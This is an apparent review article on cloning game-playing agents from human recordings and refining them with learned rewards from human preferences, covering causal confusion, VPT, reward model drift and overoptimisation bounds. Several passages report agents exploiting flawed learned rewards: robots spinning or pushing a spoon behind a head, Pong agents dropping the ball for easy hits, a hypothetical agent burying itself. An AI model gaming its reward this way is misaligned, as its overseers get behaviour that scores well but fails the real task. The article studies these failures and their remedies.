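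The usual check on a cloned policy is its accuracy on unseen recordings, which can be higher for the worse policy. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes an extreme case with drones. Each command in the expert's flights was so close to the previous one that repeating the previous command matched the recordings almost exactly. The cloned policy completed none of its 60 missions, but no test on recorded data revealed the problem.

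The policy follows the wrong rule even on the expert's own frames. Distribution shift exposes this fault, though some researchers regard the two as the same problem. This distinction affects the choice of remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes DAgger as a general but resource-intensive remedy. In the drone experiments, however, DAgger left the shortcut in place on the expert's frames, and it did not settle on a good policy in further rounds while the last command remained visible.

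Causal confusion is hard to diagnose from behaviour alone. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation*, Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki (2022) found that a cloned agent searching for a cave in Minecraft got stuck for long periods in 14 of 20 three-minute games. Often it kept walking into a step one block high. A policy that presses "forward" because it was already pressing "forward" would behave this way, but so would a policy trained on too few examples of climbing steps. Malato and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second, and short human takeovers reduced the problem.

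### Do larger models and more data help?

Scale seems to reduce causal confusion without removing it. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,300 hours of human play in dozens of games and trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate it. Their policies receive past actions as well as past frames, so they could easily learn to copy those actions.

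To measure how much a policy relied on the images, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the action history unchanged, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. If a policy relied only on past actions, its predictions would stay the same. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames.

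They found something similar in a toy version of the brake-light problem, where deeper networks were quicker to learn to brake for the obstacle. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the right rule.

The score measures whether the images affect the policy's choice, not whether they help the policy choose well. It kept rising even after networks had begun to overfit their training data.

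The choice of loss matters too. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a large multi-game agent, compares the ordinary cloning loss with one that discourages repetition. The ordinary loss gave higher overall accuracy (59% against 47%), but largely because the policy copied its previous action. The modified loss did much better on actions that differed from the previous one, reaching 39% accuracy. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives five times the normal weight to moments when the player's held keys changed.

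These results may differ because copying fits some recordings better than others. In human play, copying the previous action fails whenever the player changes keys, so a large network can still lower its loss by using the images. If copying fits perfectly, the images can't lower the loss any further. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot design in which part of the policy can produce exactly the right output by copying its input, and no amount of data removes that shortcut. It adds that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or an expert who can be consulted, and that nobody has shown one of these fixes working on another form.

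Preferences could in principle correct causal confusion, just as they could teach a stuck agent to get free of a wall. The closest evidence comes from scores rather than preference comparisons. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They ran it in the game with different subsets and used only each episode's total reward to estimate which inputs to keep.

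In Pong, another network had compressed the image into 30 numbers, which have about a billion possible subsets. The method had to estimate only one weight per number, and it recovered the performance lost because of the printed action. On two simpler control tasks, it took tens of episodes. People could give a rough verdict on an episode in the same way, but an ordinary preference stage adjusts a whole network rather than 30 weights, so it would probably need far more feedback.

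### Knowledge that the player had and the policy lacks

A Minecraft player who remembers passing a cave can walk straight back to it, so in recordings of such players, a long, direct walk often ends at a cave. If a cloned policy happens to set off in some direction, its walk resembles those recordings, so it predicts more walking and carries on, although nothing suggests that a cave lies ahead.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this as a mistake about evidence. Its simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model of the expert's play correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

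Write $\theta$ for what the expert knew, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the result. A model that watches the expert should update its estimate of $\theta$ by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor belongs in the formula because the expert knew $\theta$ when choosing $a$. If the policy chose $a$ without access to $\theta$, the choice is not evidence about $\theta$, and the factor should be left out. An ordinary cloned policy that remembers its actions still includes the factor, so it wrongly counts its own actions as evidence about $\theta$.

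The effect can be strong, as another of their examples shows. The player faces a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the policy's first pull is arm 3 and it pays nothing. The estimated chance that arm 3 is the best then rises from 20% to 33% with the middle factor, but falls to 8% without it. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the ordinary imitator mostly kept pulling a wrong arm. In three runs without the factor, the player ended up mainly pulling the best one.

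A larger network or more recordings will not remove this bias, because the recordings accurately describe people who knew more than the policy does. The bias shrinks when the screen shows what the player knew. A half-finished fence shows most of the player's plan, while an empty plain shows very little of it. Ortega and colleagues show that training can remove the bias if the policy acts and an expert who knows $\theta$ then supplies the action they would have taken. This procedure resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. They leave open how to remove the bias using a fixed set of recordings.

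Cloning can work even when the demonstrator has information that the policy lacks. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations from scripts that could read the positions of enemies and targets directly from the game. The policy received only the current frame but still learned many short tasks well. It performed poorly on maps of the shooter Doom where it had to look for enemies and supplies outside its view, because it had no memory of where it had already searched.

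A longer history would help with that, but it would also show the policy its own recent moves, and the policy could learn to repeat them. Kanervisto and colleagues left out past frames partly because including them had made their agents worse, both in Minecraft and in another game.

Preference training can correct the false inference because it trains the policy on the results of its own moves. A policy that walks across an empty plain will lose comparisons to one that looks around. But preferences cannot supply the missing memory. The policy would have to learn to search for what the player remembered and went straight to, and a clone may seldom search if the people it copied had no need to.

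### Copying good and bad players alike

The cloning loss does not distinguish good players from bad ones. If 70% of players in some situation dig and 30% place a block, a policy that digs with probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. More recordings make the policy match this proportion more exactly, even if placing the block is the better move. When players have different goals, the policy can also mix actions that make sense separately but not together.

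Liu and colleagues found such a conflict when they cloned several kinds of scripted play and tested the policies in new games. A policy that learned from combat and dodging scored 0.81 in a dodging game. Adding obstacle-course demonstrations cut the score to 0.43, because the policy kept moving forward and fell sooner. The smaller share of dodging data does not explain the drop, because adding combat to dodging had already halved that share without lowering the score.

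The researchers also compared policies that copied human and scripted play in Minecraft, using about 8.7 hours of each on the same training tasks. The policy that copied scripts did better on unfamiliar tasks after every round of training, by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about mixed skill, because the scripts differ from people in several ways at once. They act consistently and never wander, and the researchers kept only their successful attempts.

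Varied behaviour may also need a larger network. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that cloning human-like demonstrations can take 500 million parameters, even when the policy receives exact positions instead of images. The type of network used may account for part of that size.

This is the fault that learning from human preferences is best suited to correct. As with the launch pads in Bleeding Edge, the policy already shows the good behaviour some of the time, and training on preferences only has to make it more frequent. Preferences are less useful if the data included so few good players that the clone rarely plays like them.

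### Rare key presses that decide the episode

Making a wooden pickaxe accounts for about 0.01% of the recorded data that Kanervisto and colleagues used. Their agents reliably gathered wood and made crafting tables but rarely placed them, which a player must do to make a pickaxe. When the researchers scripted the crafting actions, the scores of three agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

Rarity alone does not explain the failure, because the same agents consistently gave the pickaxe action a probability above 50% when they could carry it out. The agents' list of items may make the right moment for a pickaxe easier to recognise than the right moment to put down a table. Neither giving rare actions more weight in the loss nor discarding samples that contained only common actions helped.

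Ending the episode at the right moment is particularly hard to learn by copying. In the waterfall task, people press Escape about once every 1,680 steps. A policy could match that frequency by pressing it with probability 1/1,680 at every step, regardless of what is on the screen. It would then end 39% of its attempts within the first 42 seconds, which is half the average human time. As with emptying the bucket, learning the right moment does little to reduce the loss.

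A policy may have the necessary skill and still not use it. In one maze in the shooter Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Yue and colleagues' policies never pressed all three without instructions, but they succeeded much more often when given the text "press the red button". Step by step, walking past a button differs very little from expert play, but it leaves the door shut.

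Preferences could make the right presses more likely, provided that the policy makes them now and then and the clips include them.

### VPT: cloning 70,000 hours of Minecraft

Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, tested how much cloning could achieve with a very large amount of data. Online videos of Minecraft show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while a program recorded their actions, and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the action from earlier frames alone, because it doesn't require working out what the player plans to do. If a block appears in front of the player in the next frame, the player must have placed it.

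Trained on 1,962 hours of recordings, the model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in contractor play that was not in its training data. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours would have been enough for most purposes.

Web searches produced about 270,000 hours of video, and a filter kept about 70,000. The filter selected footage of the ordinary survival mode without logos or the player's face, but did not check how well anyone played. Many search terms were aimed at beginners, such as "minecraft survival for noobs", although a video for beginners may well show an expert. The contractors did not need experience with the game either. The inverse dynamics model then supplied the missing actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters cloned the behaviour in the labelled videos.

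Without further training, the policy could chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it made no tools.

Baker and colleagues then continued cloning on two narrower sets of recordings, with very different results:

| Further cloning on | Amount | Crafting tables | Planks | Logs | New skills |
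|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos of the first minutes of a new game | about 3,000 hours | 2.5 times as many | 6.1 times | 4.3 times | None, only refinement of existing ones |
| Contractors building a basic house | about 420 hours | 213 times as many | 59 times | 7 times | Making wooden and stone tools |

The smaller set had a much larger effect. The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so they mainly changed the mix of the policy's training data. The house recordings were new and included exact key presses. The contractors also shared one goal, and many began by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

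The number of tables made is an imperfect measure of skill, because a player needs only one at a time. Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate. The house recordings cover only the opening of a game, when making a table is sensible, so the policy may have kept acting as if the game had just begun.

The amount of video used for cloning still mattered. After training on house building, policies first trained on the full video collection made far more tables and wooden tools than policies first trained on less, and only they made stone tools. Cloning from the broad data had apparently taught the policy skills that it did not show until it was trained on narrower data. Training on human preferences would also be meant to bring out such skills.

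Adding video does not always improve play, though. Yue and colleagues used the same method to add about ten times as much unlabelled video to their own recordings. The policy's loss on test recordings fell substantially, but the judges did not significantly prefer its play.

More recent results also favour well-chosen demonstrations. On a set of Minecraft instruction tasks, Liu and colleagues report 3.5% success for VPT and 69.6% for their own policy, which cloned 150 hours of scripted play. That comparison is unfair to VPT, because VPT cannot take instructions and their policy began as a pretrained vision-language model. In a closer comparison, two policies started from the same pretrained network. The one that cloned 27 hours of scripted play reached 46% success, and the one that cloned about 145 hours of human play reached 32%, although the training procedures also differed.

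## Why does a learned reward become less reliable as training changes the player?

In the simplest version of the hybrid, people compare only clips from the cloned policy, and reinforcement learning then changes that policy. The more the policy changes, the less its behaviour resembles those clips. The reward model still scores every frame, but it is now extrapolating from the clips it was trained on.

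Suppose people compare clips of a clone searching for a cave in Minecraft, and prefer clips that end inside one. Caves are dark, so a reward model that measures only darkness would predict most of their choices. The clone's clips would rarely reveal the mistake, because the clone seldom sees a dark screen outside caves. Reinforcement learning would reveal it quickly, because an agent can also darken the screen by digging itself into the ground.

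More labels on the clone's behaviour may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the reward model weights that best fit human judgement on the clone's behaviour with those that best fit it on the current policy's behaviour. Training on labels from the clone leads to the first set of weights, however many labels there are. The two sets generally match only if the policy has not changed or the network can reproduce human judgement exactly. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, a reward model ranked the starting policy's actions accurately but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

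This kind of reward model drift comes from changes in the policy, so it happens even if the reward model is frozen. Retraining the reward model creates a different problem, because the policy then has to learn from a reward that changes. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms partly because they work well with changing rewards. Annotators may also change their standards, which makes old labels wrong even for the clips they describe, and someone then has to relabel those clips.

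Drift does not always lead to overoptimisation. A reward model that overrates all new behaviour by the same amount still ranks that behaviour correctly.

### Fitting the labels for the wrong reasons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made the comparisons from a known true reward, so the researchers could check the results. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

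| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon backwards along one axis therefore correlated with success, and the reward model gave higher scores the further back the spoon went. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, attempts with fast arm movements did slightly better in the data. Reinforcement learning took this weak correlation to an extreme, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

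The reinforcement learning worked, since the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the policy that reached the target scored 3.4. This is another case of causal confusion, but here the learned reward, rather than the policy, depends on the misleading clue.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the model misused a relevant input, the spoon's position. A reward model for a game usually receives whole images, so a designer can't easily remove the misleading parts.

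### How large can the gap become?

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives a simple bound on the damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The bound applies to a planner that searches over $N$ candidate plans, all close to what a cloned policy would do, and gives more weight to those with high learned scores. Every plan starts with weight $1/N$, and the search multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by $w_i$.

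Let $e_i$ be the scorer's error on plan $i$, meaning the learned score minus the true return (the total true reward). The search has an apparent gain, measured by learned scores, and a real gain, measured by true returns. The difference between them is

$$\text{apparent gain} - \text{real gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

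$$|\text{apparent gain} - \text{real gain}| \;\le\; \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and $s$ measures how far the search has moved from equal weights. Subtracting $\bar e$ removes any error common to all the plans, which would not change their ranking.

If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 256 plans, that plan has $w=256$ and the others have $w=0$, so $s=\sqrt{255}$, or about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be about 2.8 above average. With an error spread of 0.1, the gap is at most 1.6, so the real gain is at least 1.2. With an error spread of 0.2, the gap could reach 3.2, so the chosen plan could be worse than an average one.

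Picking plans less aggressively is safer. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best 64 plans, $s$ is only 1.7. The apparent gain falls to about 1.3, but an error spread of 0.2 can now take away at most 0.35.

In the worst case, the scorer is right about 255 plans and badly overrates the one the planner picks. A search for the highest score tends to find such errors. Bakshi and Bose also proved that no selection can guarantee a gain once the spread of the errors reaches the spread of the learned scores.

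The same inequality applies to whole episodes, but it is much weaker over a long horizon. Suppose training raises the probability of one key press from 50% to 55%, independently at each of the 1,680 steps of an average waterfall attempt. This change compounds to an $s$ of about 4,300. The real loss may be far below the bound, but the inequality no longer gives a useful guarantee.

### A test of harder search

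Bakshi and Bose tested this on simulated robots. At each step, their planner produced 256 plans by adding noise to the cloned policy's next 20 actions, and ran them in an exact simulator. The planner weighted each plan by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and carried out the first action of the weighted average. With $\lambda=3$ the search favours high-scoring plans only mildly, while with $\lambda=0.01$ it puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring plan. Because the simulator was exact, the planner could not fail by mispredicting what its actions would do.

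The tasks included two running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. For each runner, the scorer learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, of which 73% matched the true ranking for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a deliberately noisy program supplied up to 2,000 comparisons per task, of which 86–88% matched the true ranking. The two researchers also compared drawer and plate clips without knowing which had the higher return. When they chose a winner, they picked the higher-return clip about 97% of the time.

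The table shows average true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
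| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

The largest loss was on the drawer task with human labels, where hard search cut the cloned policy's return by 76%. Hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy alone opened it in all 10. Across the tasks, the scorers still correctly predicted 75–97% of the comparisons held back from training, with the highest accuracy on the human drawer labels. Hopper is less clear, because hard search did badly there even with the true reward. The robot often fell over beyond the 20 steps that the planner considered.

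The human labels failed because the annotator called 55 of the 300 drawer pairs ties. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the annotator had been able to decide, still ranked by true return, it never opened the drawer. The planner needed the order of the close pairs, which a person could not judge. In recorded runs, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

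Accuracy on held-back comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the original data. One drawer scorer was right on 88% of them, but its scores correlated only 0.07 with true returns on the plans the planner was choosing between. A scorer that received camera images was right on 87%, but hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. The Minecraft team whose accurate reward model did not help its agent may have had a similar problem.

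Learned rewards worked in some cases. Hard search improved performance on the window task with every number of labels tried. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, where its return was 948 compared with the clone's 898. On the plate task, its return with the same number of labels was only 319.

These experiments use simulated control tasks rather than games, and most of the averages come from 10 runs. The planner searches at run time and never retrains the policy, whereas the preference stage changes the policy's weights over millions of steps. The losses may therefore differ in size in games, but their cause probably carries over, because both methods start from a clone and select behaviour by a learned score.

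### What happened in Atari

Atari experiments had shown the same problem in policies that do train on the reward. In a 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent was still playing at random. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A likely reason is that a random player loses most points, so the early clips showed many examples of losing and few of winning.

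A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tested the hybrid on nine Atari games. An expert game tester supplied three to nine recorded episodes of each. In the full version, the reward model received 500 comparisons of the clone's clips and then 6,300 more spread over 50 million agent steps. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons.

Adding preferences worked better than imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in the games that are hard to explore. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, clearly helped. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the tester had played rather badly.

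The next table compares the tester's average score with those of two agents that used the same learning method, one trained on the learned reward and the other on the game's actual score.

| Game | Human tester | Hybrid, learned reward | Same method, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
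| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The hybrid beat the tester's average in only three games, and the tester was weak in at least two of them. But the learned reward was often not the main limitation. In Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent trained on the true score also scored far below the tester. The learned reward hurt performance much more in Hero and Seaquest.

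Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model had already learned from comparisons made throughout a successful run. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed.

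The frozen reward model's training data included good play, but only from the earlier agent. The new agent found other behaviour that the model scored too highly, and no new human feedback corrected the error. When comparisons continued during training, the problem appeared only temporarily, and more often when the labels contained mistakes.

Human annotators also made some rewards wrong from the beginning, independently of drift. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit at the restart.

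### The shape of the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimisation in language models. Collecting thousands of human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

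They measured the distance moved as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. One is for picking the best of $n$ answers, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

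Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller policies.

Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula used for reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

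Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Moving beyond $K\approx\log(1+2pM)$ cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. With $p=1$, the 6,800 comparisons of the Atari experiments would support a KL divergence of about 9.5. Ten times as many comparisons would support 11.8 and raise the ceiling by only 11%. Formulas of this form fitted their language-model experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

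This budget is small for a long game. The change described earlier, from 50% to 55% on one key throughout a waterfall attempt, already uses 8.4 of the 9.5. The comparison is rough because the simplified model leaves out the fact that similar behaviours in a game have similar quality, so a label on one gives information about the others.

### Labelling what the agent does now

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. The best evidence from games comes from Atari, and Bakshi and Bose found the same with their planner. They kept the drawer budget at 500 synthetic labels but spent half of it on the planner's own behaviour, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also used several scorers and penalised plans on which the scorers disagreed, the return reached 975, about as good as with 2,000 labels from the original data and better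 than the clone.

New labels still arrive after the policy has changed. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human annotators, they came about every six hours, or 1.2 million agent steps. Between batches, the agent could exploit any fault in the current reward model.

A learned reward's reliability also depends on which clips people compare. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. They train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its episodes and those of a reference policy. If the trained policy's episode scores higher under the hand-written reward but loses the comparison, the correction is trained to lower the reward for what the policy did instead of raising the reward for the other episode. In sequential control tasks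 with simulated preferences, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the hybrid, the clone could serve as the reference policy.

Demonstrations can help in a similar way. Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled the tester's clips as better than the clone's. This improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and in Private Eye it prevented the serious damage that preferences otherwise caused. It worsened results in Breakout, because the tester had not used the game's best tactic.

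### Staying close to the clone

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting policy and worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving the reward model's training data and got worse results. They estimated the divergence with another network, which the agent could also exploit. A KL penalty may still be worth using to protect cloned skills.

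A penalty based on the χ² divergence, the square of the distance $s$, has stronger theoretical support. Bakshi and Bose proved that it gives the best guaranteed gain if the spread of the scorer's errors is known. This spread is unknown in practice, so they estimated it by having an oracle rank 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by true return. The table compares this calibrated rule with simpler fixes under hard search.

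| | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| No fix | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| χ² weights, fixed strength | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² with calibrated strength | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

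The calibrated rule was the safest, but it did worse than the clone alone on all three tasks. With human labels, it did no search at all. It prevented most of the damage by preventing most of the optimisation, so it is more useful as a warning that the reward model is not good enough than as a way to improve the agent. At equal distances from the clone, χ² weights and ordinary weights gave similar true returns, which suggests that the χ² rule helped mainly by keeping the agent closer to the clone.

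The calibration also needs rankings from someone who did not label the clips. When the person who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10.

The cautious ensemble averages the scores of five reward models and subtracts one standard deviation. This works when the models' scores differ on unfamiliar behaviour, as they did on the drawer task with synthetic labels. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, and the spread of their scores understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

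### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct drift without new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight of a pair of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a_2\mid x)}$$

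One method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy. After each round, it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original clone. On a text-summarising task judged by a large reward model, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with this method, compared with 62.9% with standard training.

Much of the improvement may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the penalty's reference policy raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weights also differed very little between pairs, because the researchers raised each ratio to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair a million times more likely under the new policy counted at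 most 1.4% more.

This correction would be harder to use in a long game, because the probabilities multiply over every step and the ratios become extreme. For a short clip, the weight also depends on how often each policy reaches the clip's starting situation, which is hard to calculate. If the clone never dug itself into the ground in any labelled clip, reweighting those clips cannot train the reward model to penalise it.

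In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead update part of the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. This raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points without new human labels. But the training pairs come from the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so if it overrates some new behaviour, the update can reinforce the mistake.

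## Why are human comparisons a weak guide to long tasks?

Fresh labels can slow reward model drift, but they do not change how much a person can learn from a clip. A two-second clip of house-building may show the agent placing a plank, but not whether the plank will end up in a wall or whether the agent took it from a villager's house. A recording of the whole attempt shows both, but the person still makes only one choice between two recordings, each containing up to 14,400 actions.

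### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative to the reward model per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range, which lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison.

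The table applies these figures to the twelve-minute house task. It assumes that the person watches longer recordings one after the other.

| Length of each recording | Share of the attempt | Time per comparison | Comparisons in 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (40 steps) | 0.3% | 3–5 seconds | 288–480 |
| 30 seconds (600 steps) | 4% | 1 minute | 24 |
| 12 minutes (14,400 steps) | 100% | 24 minutes | 1 |

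Short clips produce far more answers than full recordings, but many of those answers may be poor. In Q\*bert, Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Two short clips from a long build also tend to differ little in real progress. *S-EPOA* (2024) found that when people compared clips of simulated robots, their choices matched the true ranking less often as the difference in true reward shrank. Watching full recordings does not guarantee a clear answer either. Milani and colleagues report that 44% of the judges' answers on the house task in the 2022 competition were draws.

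Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, worked out the trade-off for a judge who can watch a fixed number of steps. In their model, the judge values a clip by the reward inside it plus a guess at what will follow. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how good the policy is comes to at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here $L$ is the length of a clip, $N$ is the total number of steps watched, and $\nu$ is the largest possible error in the judge's guess. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shortening the clips reduces the left-hand term, because the judge can watch more of them in the same time, but it increases the right-hand term, because the guess then covers more of the discounted reward.

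A reasonable discount factor for the house task would be $1-1/14{,}400$. With that factor, a two-second clip leaves 99.7% of the guessing error. Halving the error requires a clip of about 10,000 steps, which is more than eight minutes.

Assmus and colleagues compared clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps with whole episodes on simulated robots, keeping the total number of steps watched the same. At the longest horizons, at least one clip length beat every method that compared whole episodes. However, the judge was a program that added the reward from the rest of the episode to each clip's score, and a person watching only the clip could not know that reward. The program also answered 50 times per pair, and a training run with 20-step clips and 1,000-step episodes would use over 11 million answers.

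Clip length matters less in some tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tested one family of methods on a simulated walking robot and found that clips of 25 and 200 steps gave similar results in most cases, although its authors had expected the longer ones to help. Strides look much alike, so a short clip of walking shows most of what a judge needs, unlike a short clip of building a house.

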